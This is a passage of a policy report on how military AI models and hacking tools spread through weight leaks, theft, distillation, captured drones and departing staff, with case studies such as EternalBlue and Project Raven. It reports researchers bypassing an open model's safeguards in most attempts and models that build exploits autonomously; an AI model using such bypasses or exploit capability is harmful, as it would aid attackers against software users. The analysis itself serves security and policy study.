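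### Two leaks from authorised recipients

The best-known leaks of model weights involved civilian models that a company had shared with people it trusted. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but too many people already had them. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download in July 2023, so people who used the leaked copies were four to five months ahead of the official release.

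In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, later confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a company trace which customer leaked a file but cannot bring the file back. Mensch did not try to have the model removed. He jokingly asked the uploader to consider giving credit.

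In both cases an ordinary recipient passed on the company's weights and no one broke in. Each additional recipient made such a leak more likely. Military customers are stricter, since their staff face prison for leaking secrets and their networks are closed to the internet. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a military model would leak, but they do show how little the owner can do after a leak.

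### The free alternative

A criminal gains little by stealing a model once free models are as good. In June 2026, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that free models had already caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected security defenders because it could build complete exploits on its own.

That was a few months early. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2, then probably the best open-weight model for hacking, to be "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Z.ai released its successor GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in September, about five months after Claude Mythos Preview was announced, that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits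 on its own. They used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's tests also suggested that the model was very capable at hacking.

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that combines many tests into one score. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights becoming public. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A criminal can use Kimi, but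 a Western police force that is barred from using Chinese software would have to wait for something like Ergo.

The gap on release day is the better guide to how long a stolen model would have stayed ahead, because it measures the time from a closed model's debut to the arrival of a free equivalent. Raschka found gaps of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1, so three months is a fair rough estimate.

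The gap is longer on other measures. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, by accident or on purpose, which would make open models look closer to the leading models than they are.

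In hacking, open-weight models are about six to seven months behind closed ones, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the underlying scores. In October, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

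AISI's own tests in the summer put open models four months behind closed ones on short, separate hacking tasks and up to seven months behind on long simulated attacks, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave less weight to the simulated attacks because it had fewer of them. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the newest open model performed about as well as a closed one from June on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out in November, so the gap was about five months.

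Kimi reached that level even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the removal lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor. Open models may therefore lag most in the abilities their developers choose to hold back, but Moonshot held back very little.

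### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model's lead is roughly the gap minus the time between the model's public release and the thief getting it running. With a gap of three months for general ability and six to seven months for hacking, the lead works out as follows.

| When the thief has the model running | Lead in general ability | Lead in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months before public release | about 6 months | 9 to 10 months |
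| On release day | about 3 months | 6 to 7 months |
| 1 month after release | about 2 months | 5 to 6 months |
| 3 months after release | none | 3 to 4 months |
| 6 months after release | none | up to 1 month |

If the Pentagon takes the full 30 days that its deployment target allows, a thief who copies a model on its first day on a military network is in the third row at best. A thief who breaks into the developer could be in the first row, because developers have their models for some time before release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models, so an unreleased model's lead could be much longer than the lead in the public figures. The military's copy of an ordinary commercial model is therefore usually less valuable to steal than the developer's.

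The table assumes that companies will keep publishing strong models at the current pace. If they stopped, or governments made them stop, stolen weights would stay ahead of published models for longer. According to Mozilla, officials in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### What the free models leave out

Open-weight models supply general ability and, increasingly, hacking ability with few refusals, but not skills that depend on secret data. A company with no recordings of a particular submarine cannot train a model to recognise its engine, however many chips it has. As Khlaaf and colleagues point out, narrow models that a military builds for one purpose can do that job better than a general model. The gap in general ability can't be used to estimate how long such a narrow model would stay ahead, because developers of open models are not trying to match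 it.

A copy of an enemy's model is also useful for reasons unrelated to how capable the model is. A rival army that had the exact model searching for its tanks could privately test decoys and paint against it until the model missed the tanks. This advantage would last until the owner replaced or retrained the model. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that inputs which fool one large model often fool others. If so, the rival could practise partly on a free model, but it would still need to try a trick on the real one to know that it worked.

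The last items on the list are secrets in the weights and connections to military equipment. The objection that free models soon catch up is therefore strong when the thief is a gang that wants help with fraud or hacking, but weak when it is a foreign intelligence service that wants to know what an army can see.

### Exploits last longer than a model's lead

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). The flaws behind them stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after they were first discovered. A quarter stayed hidden for less than a year and a half, and a quarter for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a stockpile.

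A model's lead over its free rivals lasts months because several laboratories are working towards the same abilities with similar methods. An exploit stays valuable for years because it depends on one mistake in one program, and often nobody else looks there.

The exploits in RAND's data date from 2002 to 2016, and AI has since made flaws much easier to find. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. So the average life of a secret exploit is probably shorter now.

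A repair stops an exploit only on devices that install it, and publishing the repair shows attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how quickly attackers could use that information. Mozilla had published repairs for Firefox that had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 reverse-engineered the repairs to build working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using about 1,000 dollars of computing.

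AISI notes that once a model's weights are out, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI was writing about deliberate releases, but the same applies to stolen copies. Police can still shut down a server that runs a stolen model, and courts can order websites to delete it, as long as they can find the copies.

Defenders can repair the software that the stolen model would attack. If they have newer models, they can find many of the same flaws first, and the stolen model becomes less dangerous as they fix them. But during a six-month lead, a stolen hacking model could find flaws that nobody else notices for years, and the thief could still exploit them after free models had caught up.

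## Theft by outsiders, and copying from tools seen in use

Outsiders can steal a tool by taking its files, such as model weights or the code of an exploit, or copy it by rebuilding it from what it does in use. A thief normally has to get into the network of the owner or of somebody else who holds a copy, and the owner can try to keep thieves out. A copier only has to encounter the tool while it is working, perhaps as the victim of a cyberattack or as a customer typing questions into a chat window. Better security at headquarters doesn't prevent this kind of copying, because an agency cannot use a tool on people without exposing it to them.

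The best evidence on both comes from hacking tools that intelligence agencies lost between about 2014 and 2017.

### The Shadow Brokers

In mid-August 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted some hacking tools online and invited bids for the rest. It said they came from the Equation Group, the name the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky had given a year earlier to an unusually skilled team of hackers. Security researchers believe this team was a unit of the NSA. Hardly anyone bid, and over the next eight months the group gave its material away in batches.

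*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), by two researchers at the security company Check Point, gives the order of events. On 8 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers published a list of their files, and anyone who knew the names could tell that the group held working attacks on Windows. Microsoft cancelled its February security updates. On 14 March it released fixes for a first set of the flaws that the tools relied on, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published their best-known batch, which included EternalBlue, an exploit that could take over a Windows computer across a network without the user clicking on anything. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years.

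The repair was already a month old when the exploit became public, but many computer owners had not installed it. On 12 May, four weeks later, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread from one computer to the next. It was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

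NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence.

Nobody has added up the costs to all the victims, and the published estimates disagree. Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the cost of both WannaCry and NotPetya in the billions. The British health department estimated that WannaCry cost the health service in England alone 92 million pounds, so Itkin and Cohen's worldwide figure seems too low. The usual figure for NotPetya is a White House estimate of about 10 billion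 dollars.

The NSA's tools did not cause all of that damage. NotPetya also collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to log in to others, including computers that had Microsoft's patch. Without EternalBlue it would still have done serious harm, though probably less and more slowly. Both attackers were also states with their own hackers. The leak saved them work and gave them a better tool than they had, but they were already carrying out cyberattacks.

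How the Shadow Brokers got the NSA's files is still not publicly known. In the first days, experts quoted by Fortune (2016) doubted that anyone had broken into the NSA itself. They thought it likelier that the group had found the tools on an outside computer, such as one the agency used as a stepping stone for its attacks. They had seen only the first batch, which was mostly for attacking network equipment, and the Windows tools released in April 2017 may have escaped some other way. Other people suspected an insider, like the employee who took the CIA's Vault 7 hacking tools. Investigators did find that an NSA contractor had hoarded enormous amounts of secret material at home, but prosecutors never charged the contractor with passing it to the Shadow Brokers. People often assume that outsiders stole the files, but because this is unconfirmed, the case is much better evidence of what happens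 after a loss than of how to prevent one.

Once the NSA knew it had lost EternalBlue, it could limit the damage by warning Microsoft, and everyone who installed the patch was then safe from the exploit. An agency that lost a model's weights could warn software makers about flaws its own staff had found with the model, but not about flaws the thief would find with it later.

### Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a Milan company with a few dozen employees, sold spyware for phones and computers to police forces and intelligence services. On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its internal files, including emails, contracts, customer names, the source code of its products and several exploits. Someone using the name Phineas Fisher claimed responsibility and later published an account of the break-in.

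One exploit used a flaw, unknown to Adobe, in its Flash Player, which most web browsers then relied on for video and games. Within about two days, criminals had added the exploit to exploit kits, ready-made packages that infect people who visit a booby-trapped web page. Adobe released a fix on 8 July. Researchers reading the files then found two more unknown Flash flaws, and criminals were using at least one of them before Adobe fixed both on 14 July.

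How quickly criminals first misuse a tool is a poor guide to the damage it does. They began using the Flash exploits much faster than the makers of WannaCry began using EternalBlue, and nobody had warned Adobe in advance, but the Flash exploits did far less harm. They worked only on people whose browsers loaded a malicious page, while EternalBlue needed no action by the victim and could spread a program through a whole office overnight.

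The Hacking Team breach is probably a closer parallel to military AI today than the NSA's loss. The company's customers were governments, and some of them presumably guarded their own secrets well, but the tools were on the network of a small private supplier. A government's security rules protected the tools only as far as they applied to that supplier. The companies that now supply models to the Pentagon are much larger and better defended, but like Hacking Team, they hold the original files.

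### Copying a tool from an attack

When an agency attacks a computer over a network, its code has to cross that network. A target that records its traffic also captures the attack, and a capable target can reverse-engineer it.

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported in *Buckeye* that hackers may have copied an NSA tool after seeing it in use. Symantec calls the group Buckeye, and other companies call it APT3 or Gothic Panda. Symantec does not name countries, but Axios and others link the group to China, and in November 2017 US prosecutors charged three alleged members. On 31 March 2016 the group attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. In both attacks it used a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA-linked program that gives an attacker a hidden way back into a computer. The Shadow Brokers did not appear until that August and did not release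 DoublePulsar until April 2017.

Unlike the leaked version, Buckeye's contained code for newer releases of Windows and an extra layer of concealment, which Symantec thinks DoublePulsar's original authors may have written. The group never used the Equation Group's program for controlling its tools, so it probably had only a few of those tools. To deliver DoublePulsar, it built an exploit that combined a flaw the NSA's tools also used with a second flaw that nobody else was known to have found. Buckeye was therefore a skilled team, and a less able one might have got nothing from the same recording.

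Symantec firmly established that somebody outside the NSA was using an NSA tool before the public leak. How Buckeye got the tool is less certain. Symantec says the group may have reconstructed it from captured traffic, and finds less support for a badly secured server or a disloyal insider as the source. The EU institutions' cybersecurity team, CERT-EU (2019), recorded the method as unknown. By 2021 Itkin and Cohen were describing capture from traffic as the consensus between them and Symantec's researchers, a stronger claim than Symantec had published. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News that the company had never seen such a thing before.

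Buckeye seemed to shut down in mid-2017, but somebody kept using its exploit and its version of DoublePulsar, with different malicious software, until at least September 2018. Either the group had continued under another guise or it had passed the tools to someone else.

Itkin and Cohen's own case has stronger evidence. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that a Chinese group, APT31, had been exploiting. The arms company Lockheed Martin had caught the exploit and reported it, which suggests that the target was American. At the time, the exploit was thought to be APT31's own work. Four years later, Itkin and Cohen searched for other programs containing the same unusual table of settings and found files from the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release. APT31's exploit, which they named Jian, was nearly identical to EpMe, an Equation Group exploit from 2013.

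The researchers then had to work out who had copied whom. Both programs gave a hidden window the one-letter name "h", as the Equation Group's exploits had done since 2008. Both contained the same two-character string, which made no sense to speakers of Chinese, Korean or Japanese. Jian also had code for handling Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code made sense in the Equation Group's version, EpMe, because EpMe shared a module with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. The Chinese developers had also left in a debugging message that misdescribed the type of flaw, a mistake the original's author is unlikely to have made.

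Jian's core is dated October 2014, about two and a half years before the tools became public in April 2017. Programmers can fake such dates, but Microsoft's fix in March 2017 is an independent check that also predates the release. The fix alone does not rule out a private deal with the Shadow Brokers, who had the files by January 2017, but the 2014 date, if genuine, makes one very unlikely.

Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the actual exploit files, in versions for both 32-bit and 64-bit computers. They say it could have got them from an NSA attack on a Chinese target, from an NSA attack on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or from the NSA's own infrastructure. Only the last would have required a break-in at the NSA. The evidence does not favour any of the three.

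If the NSA's own attack delivered the files, APT31 obtained the exploit itself without accessing the NSA's network, so the case is not quite theft or copying. An exploit has to be sent to its target to work, and it may be captured there. A large language model can instead run on a server its owner controls and send out only its answers.

### Distillation

Someone can copy part of a model's ability using only its answers. In distillation, the copier sends a stronger model a great many requests and trains their own model on the replies, so that it learns to answer similar requests in similar ways. If the stronger model also shows its working, the copier can train on that too, and their model can pick up some of the stronger model's way of solving problems. The result is a different model with different weights. The copier still needs chips, engineers and a reasonable model to start from, and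 gains little of any ability the requests didn't cover.

The method is common and often legitimate, since companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, warned of illegitimate uses in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of collecting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies gained access through the American companies' interfaces for programmers, cloud providers, resellers that hide users' identities, and grey-market relays known as transfer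 stations. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

The agencies' central claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, not a supplement to it. This is hard for outsiders to check, and at least one supporting detail looks wrong. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek did publish updated versions of both its models during 2025, so the agencies may simply have been careless with the dates. The warning is still good evidence of large-scale copying, but weaker evidence of how much that copying contributed to the Chinese models.

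The agencies also state that Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If so, free models stay close behind the leading ones partly because their developers can query those models and train on the answers. A model that nobody outside an army can query would lose its lead more slowly.

Every route the agencies describe runs through services that American companies sell to the public, and a closed military network would block all of them. This is an inference from how the copiers got in, as no public test of it exists, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a spy with one working login on a classified network could send 200 requests a day without attracting attention, each producing a 1,000-token reply. Collecting a billion tokens would take 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, and the spy would still have to carry the text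 out. Someone copying a commercial service through a thousand accounts could collect as much in five days at the same rate.

If the military's model is a commercial model with a few changes, a closed network protects only those changes from copying, such as skills learned from secret data, because a copier can distil the commercial version. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified site, is an easier target than a classified system because so many people can log in to it.

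One defence the agencies recommend is for companies to alter their models' replies subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copier trains on worse material. A customer wrongly suspected of copying also gets worse answers, without being told. That is an annoyance for someone writing advertising copy, but it would be unacceptable for a military analyst working out whether a convoy is carrying missiles.

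### AI recovered from captured drones

A drone that finds its own target has to carry its model on board, so someone who recovers the wreckage may also recover the model. Ukraine has published more than any other country about what it finds in crashed drones.

In June 2025 Ukraine's defence intelligence agency described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that uses AI to search for and choose targets by itself. Its computer was a Chinese board built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, according to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). The Jetson Orin is a small computer for running AI models that costs a few hundred dollars, and companies around the world put it in robots and cameras. In August 2026 the agency reported the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, but said only that this "may indicate" the use of AI (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine,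 *War&Sanctions*, 2026). It was right to be cautious, because finding a chip on a board proves only that the hardware was there (DroneXL, *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians*, 2026).

The most detailed case began on 6 July 2026, when a cheap Russian drone, a Molniya, killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. *NYT* (Meduza, 2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, gives the Ukrainian investigators' findings. The drone had a camera and a Jetson Orin module but no antenna, so nobody could have been steering it. The module was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images the drone used to stay on course. They also examined code that they said showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise, probably including propane tanks.

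All of that comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with the drone's makers. Times reporters saw two other wrecked drones and photographed the Nvidia module in each, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Neither Meduza nor DroneXL describes Ukrainian engineers running the recovered model, testing decoys against it or putting it into a drone of their own. The hardware finds are well documented, but the evidence that anyone has read the software is weak, and there is no public evidence that anyone has reused it.

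The files would be useful to the defenders even if they couldn't run the model. The terrain images show which approaches to the city the attackers have prepared, and the defenders could use the list of targets to decide what to cover or move. Running the model would be more useful, because engineers could then test camouflage against it.

Such knowledge goes out of date quickly. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, 2026) describes a visit to a secret institution under Ukraine's defence ministry, where staff dismantle recovered weapons, trace each part to its manufacturer and work out what it does. The staff estimate that an effective countermeasure takes four to six months to develop and that Russia can change the drones again after two or three months. Russia could therefore have changed a drone between one and three times before a countermeasure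 to the original version was ready. The estimate is for drones in general, and a new AI model might arrive even sooner, since replacing a model requires copying a file rather than finding a new parts supplier.

The same can happen in the other direction. Ukraine is testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza. Drones that fail there will often land where Russian engineers can collect them.

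### Guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by RAND in 2024, is the usual reference on protecting a model from thieves. It describes 38 distinct routes an attacker could take to the weights, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND sorts defences into five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

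| Security level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states' top-priority operations |

The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights from the research organisation FAR.AI, said that no company publicly states its level on this scale. The speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps doing some of level 4. If this one person's estimate is right, and the developer of a military model keeps its own copy, a foreign intelligence service would do better to attack the developer than the Pentagon's classified network, because the developer's copy might be less secure.

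Level 5 is still largely a plan. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines it as security that could plausibly defeat priority operations by institutions whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. The NSA is such an institution, and it lost its own tools. Level 5 may still be reachable, because a model in one building is easier to guard than exploits that an agency sends out to attack other people's computers, but buying better software probably won't be enough.

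RAND's advice includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. This slows developers, because engineers handle the weights constantly when they train, test and repair a model. A less disruptive precaution is to cap how fast data can leave the machines that hold the model. At 10 megabits per second, a 500-gigabyte model would take more than four and a half days to leave, and defenders might notice in that time. The same connection could still carry text answers to about 3,000 people at once, if each received 100 tokens a second, but the cap would hamper users who wanted images or video. It is useless for small models, because a 50-megabyte program for spotting vehicles would be gone in 40 seconds.

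### Keeping the model off the battlefield

An enemy who captures a truck or laptop connected to a model in a distant data centre gets the device and a login that the owner can cancel, but not the model. OpenAI's public account of its Pentagon agreement describes this arrangement.

If the model stays in a data centre, the user depends on a connection. That is acceptable for drafting a report at a regional headquarters, but much less so near the front, where both sides jam radio signals. The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so there was no radio link for Ukraine to jam. Drones like these carry a model on board so that they can work without a connection. If they relied on a data centre to identify what they saw, nobody could copy the model from a captured drone, but the drones would often miss.

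Armies can limit what a captured drone reveals by keeping the large model and the training data at home and sending out only a small model for one task. The captor could then learn how the drone recognises vehicles but would not get the thousands of labelled pictures used to train it. The drone might still carry material worth examining, like the terrain images in Zaporizhzhia.

### Protecting a model inside a device

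When a model has to be carried into the field, its builders can encrypt the stored file, so that someone who removes the memory chip finds only scrambled data. They can also design the device to erase the decryption key when it loses power or detects tampering, and load only the maps needed for one mission.

These protections can also cause problems for soldiers. A device that erases itself when someone opens it may also do so after a hard landing, and a forgotten code can leave a unit without its equipment in the middle of a fight. The military also has to create keys for thousands of drones and deliver them safely to the front. Even then, encryption cannot fully protect a model, because the device has to decrypt it to use it, and an enemy with an intact device and a good laboratory has months to study it. Some of the Russian drones failed to explode and stayed largely whole. It is unknown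 whether their makers skipped encryption to save money, to save time or out of carelessness.

The remaining defence is to assume that the enemy will get the model and to replace it often. If the enemy needs four to six months to counter a drone, replacing the drone's model every two or three months should keep its builders ahead. But each replacement needs testing, since a model retrained to ignore last month's decoys may have started to confuse ambulances with trucks. Armies that replace their models every few weeks will be tempted to test them less.

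## Former staff and the skills they carry

Encryption and closed networks protect files, but not what an engineer remembers after changing jobs. Personnel movement spreads a capability through someone's work, lawful or unlawful, for a new employer. An insider who steals a file, by contrast, gives its new owner a capability that can be used without the insider's further help. An employer that hires a skilled hacker gains little until the hacker starts work, and may lose most of the capability when the hacker leaves.

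An engineer who leaves an arms company without any documents might spend six months at a rival firm rewriting the same drone-control program from memory. This is personnel movement because no file moved, even though the rival ends up with nearly the same program. It may still be unlawful. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Washington state ruled that memorising a former employer's client list could be as much a theft of trade secrets as taking a copy. Revealing classified information is a crime whether it comes from a document or from memory. But the engineer is allowed to use general skill, such as knowing how to keep a drone steady in wind, and courts decide case by case whether something is general skill or a remembered secret.

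No engineer could memorise a large model, since reciting a trillion weights at one per second would take almost 32,000 years. The main points of a training recipe are much easier to remember because they might fill a few pages. Staff who change jobs therefore mostly spread the ability to build models, which helps only employers that can afford to train one.

### Project Raven

The best-documented case of intelligence staff taking their skills abroad began with the US government's permission. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help with its cyber programmes while the country set up its own version of the NSA, according to *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021). CyberPoint had the State Department agreement that American firms need before they give military help to a foreign customer. The agreement allowed the company to collect information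 from communications systems inside and outside the Emirates but forbade it to target Americans. CyberPoint's team, which included more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives, became known as Project Raven.

Nine former members told Reuters that new recruits learned in a further briefing that the project's real work was breaking into other people's systems. Outsiders heard that it was about defence against terrorism. The team first targeted members of Islamic State, then foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists. One target, the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor, was later sentenced to ten years in prison. The team also collected Americans' messages, reportedly including emails of Michelle Obama, then First Lady. Some members objected and helped to write rules for handling Americans' data, but their colleagues did not always follow the rules.

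In late 2015 the Emirati authorities moved the project to DarkMatter, a local company. Some of the Americans went home and others changed employers. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke were among those who stayed. CyberPoint warned them that they could not provide the same services to DarkMatter without a new State Department agreement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68 Million* (2021), but they continued without one.

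At DarkMatter the three used material that CyberPoint had produced under its agreement, so they brought some files as well as their skills. They arranged for the company to buy "zero-click" exploits, which break into a phone without its owner doing anything, from two American firms. They then helped design the systems that delivered the exploits, and they supervised the spying. The Emirates could have bought the exploits without the three men, who contributed the knowledge of what to buy and how to make it work against a real target.

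In September 2021 Baier, Adams and Gericke settled with the US Justice Department, which had charged them with conspiring to supply military services abroad without a licence, in breach of the Arms Export Control Act and its regulations, and with conspiring to commit computer and access-device fraud. The department had never before charged hacking as a breach of the arms regulations. The men agreed to pay 750,000, 600,000 and 335,000 dollars respectively over three years. They also gave up their security clearances for life, accepted limits on future jobs and promised to cooperate with the FBI. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms.

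Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, call this extraordinarily lenient and attribute it to the project's history. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendants knew their work at DarkMatter was unlawful. If the team had already spied on Americans and activists under CyberPoint's licence, the defendants could say they believed the same work at DarkMatter was lawful. Many other Americans had done similar work and faced no charges. In August 2022 the State Department imposed a separate civil penalty, a three-year ban on taking part in arms exports (US State Department, 2022).

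The spying came to light because unhappy employees talked to journalists. The Associated Press (2021) reported that the CIA had already warned of a wider trend of foreign governments hiring former US intelligence staff.

### Veterans in the spyware trade

In Israel the same movement happens every year. The army drafts most young people at 18 and sends some of the best programmers to Unit 8200, the country's counterpart to the NSA. Many leave in their early twenties with several years of hacking experience.

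Former officers have founded or run several of Israel's best-known spyware companies. Tal Dilian, who once commanded a technology unit in military intelligence, founded the Intellexa group, which sold the phone spyware Predator. The US Treasury sanctioned him in March 2024. Ehud Schneorson, a former commander of Unit 8200, co-founded Paragon, which WhatsApp accused in January 2025 of targeting about 90 of its users, including journalists. In 2019 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that DarkMatter was also luring Unit 8200 veterans, with pay of up to a million dollars a year.

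These careers are public, but no published evidence supports the allegation that the companies' products contain the Israeli army's own code. The companies hardly need the code, since people who have spent years breaking into phones for the army can write new tools. Much of this trade also does not fit the definition of proliferation, at least from Israel's side, because its defence ministry licenses the exports and so approves the customers.

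Staff also move between AI companies and the army. In March 2025 The Guardian and the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Unit 8200 had built a large language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations, with help from reservists who had experience at large technology companies. Those reservists go back to civilian jobs knowing how to build such a model. The reports contain no evidence that any of them used that knowledge elsewhere.

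### Why skill is hard to copy

Some scholars are reassured that military technology depends so much on tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down. War on the Rocks quotes Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

In the journal article *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli compare Germany's attempt to match the British navy before the First World War with China's attempt to copy American stealth fighters. Weapons became far more complex between the two, and the Gillis argue that this made copying harder by more than the spread of trade and communications made it easier. A stolen design may be out of date or leave out how to make a material, and a tiny flaw in the casting of a turbine blade can destroy an engine. Thousands of people each hold a piece of the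 missing knowledge, so hiring or kidnapping one engineer does not help much.

In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, an interview with Gady (2019), Mauro Gilli gave the example of jet engines. China had worked on them since the 1980s and spent more than 20 billion dollars in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests. The Gillis said that political scientists objected most to their argument, saying that a determined government will find a way, while engineers largely agreed with it.

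Events since then have only partly supported the argument. China now flies its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines, which fits the Gillis' view that catching up is possible but slow. Drones fit it badly. In the same interview, the Gillis said that reliable drones were harder to develop than most people admitted and that the debate about drone warfare had almost faded away. Russia and Ukraine now use small, cheap drones in enormous numbers. They did not get there by copying the large American drones the Gillis had in mind, which shows that a weapon can be very hard to copy but fairly easy to replace with something cruder.

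*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about hacking. More than 40 states have set up military cyber commands, but few can do much with them. Smeets considers people more important than exploits. A cyber force needs specialists who find flaws, write tools, test them and run the attack, as well as linguists, lawyers, strategists and analysts who know the target country. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, needed nuclear experts and a rebuilt set of centrifuges for testing, as Smeets explained in *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. The Emirates hired more than a dozen Americans as well as buying exploits, which supports this view.

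### When a model does the skilled work

The argument from tacit knowledge applies to building things, but a thief who copies a model gets one that is already built. A copied model needs only a suitable computer to run, whereas every new jet engine has to be made in a factory with the ability to make it.

Training a model can also turn a skill that nobody could write down into a file. An experienced sonar operator may recognise a submarine by its sound without being able to explain how. If the navy trains a model on thousands of recordings the operator has labelled, the model learns much of the skill, and someone can then copy the model in seconds. Carter's rule therefore protects the operator's skill only until somebody trains a good model on it.

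Free models already do much of what Smeets's hacking specialists do, including building exploits and running simulated attacks, and they can also translate stolen documents. The simulations left out choosing a target and judging how its government would respond, and a state still needs people for that. A ransomware gang attacks whoever will pay and employs no lawyers or strategists, so criminals probably gain more than governments when a model replaces hired skill.

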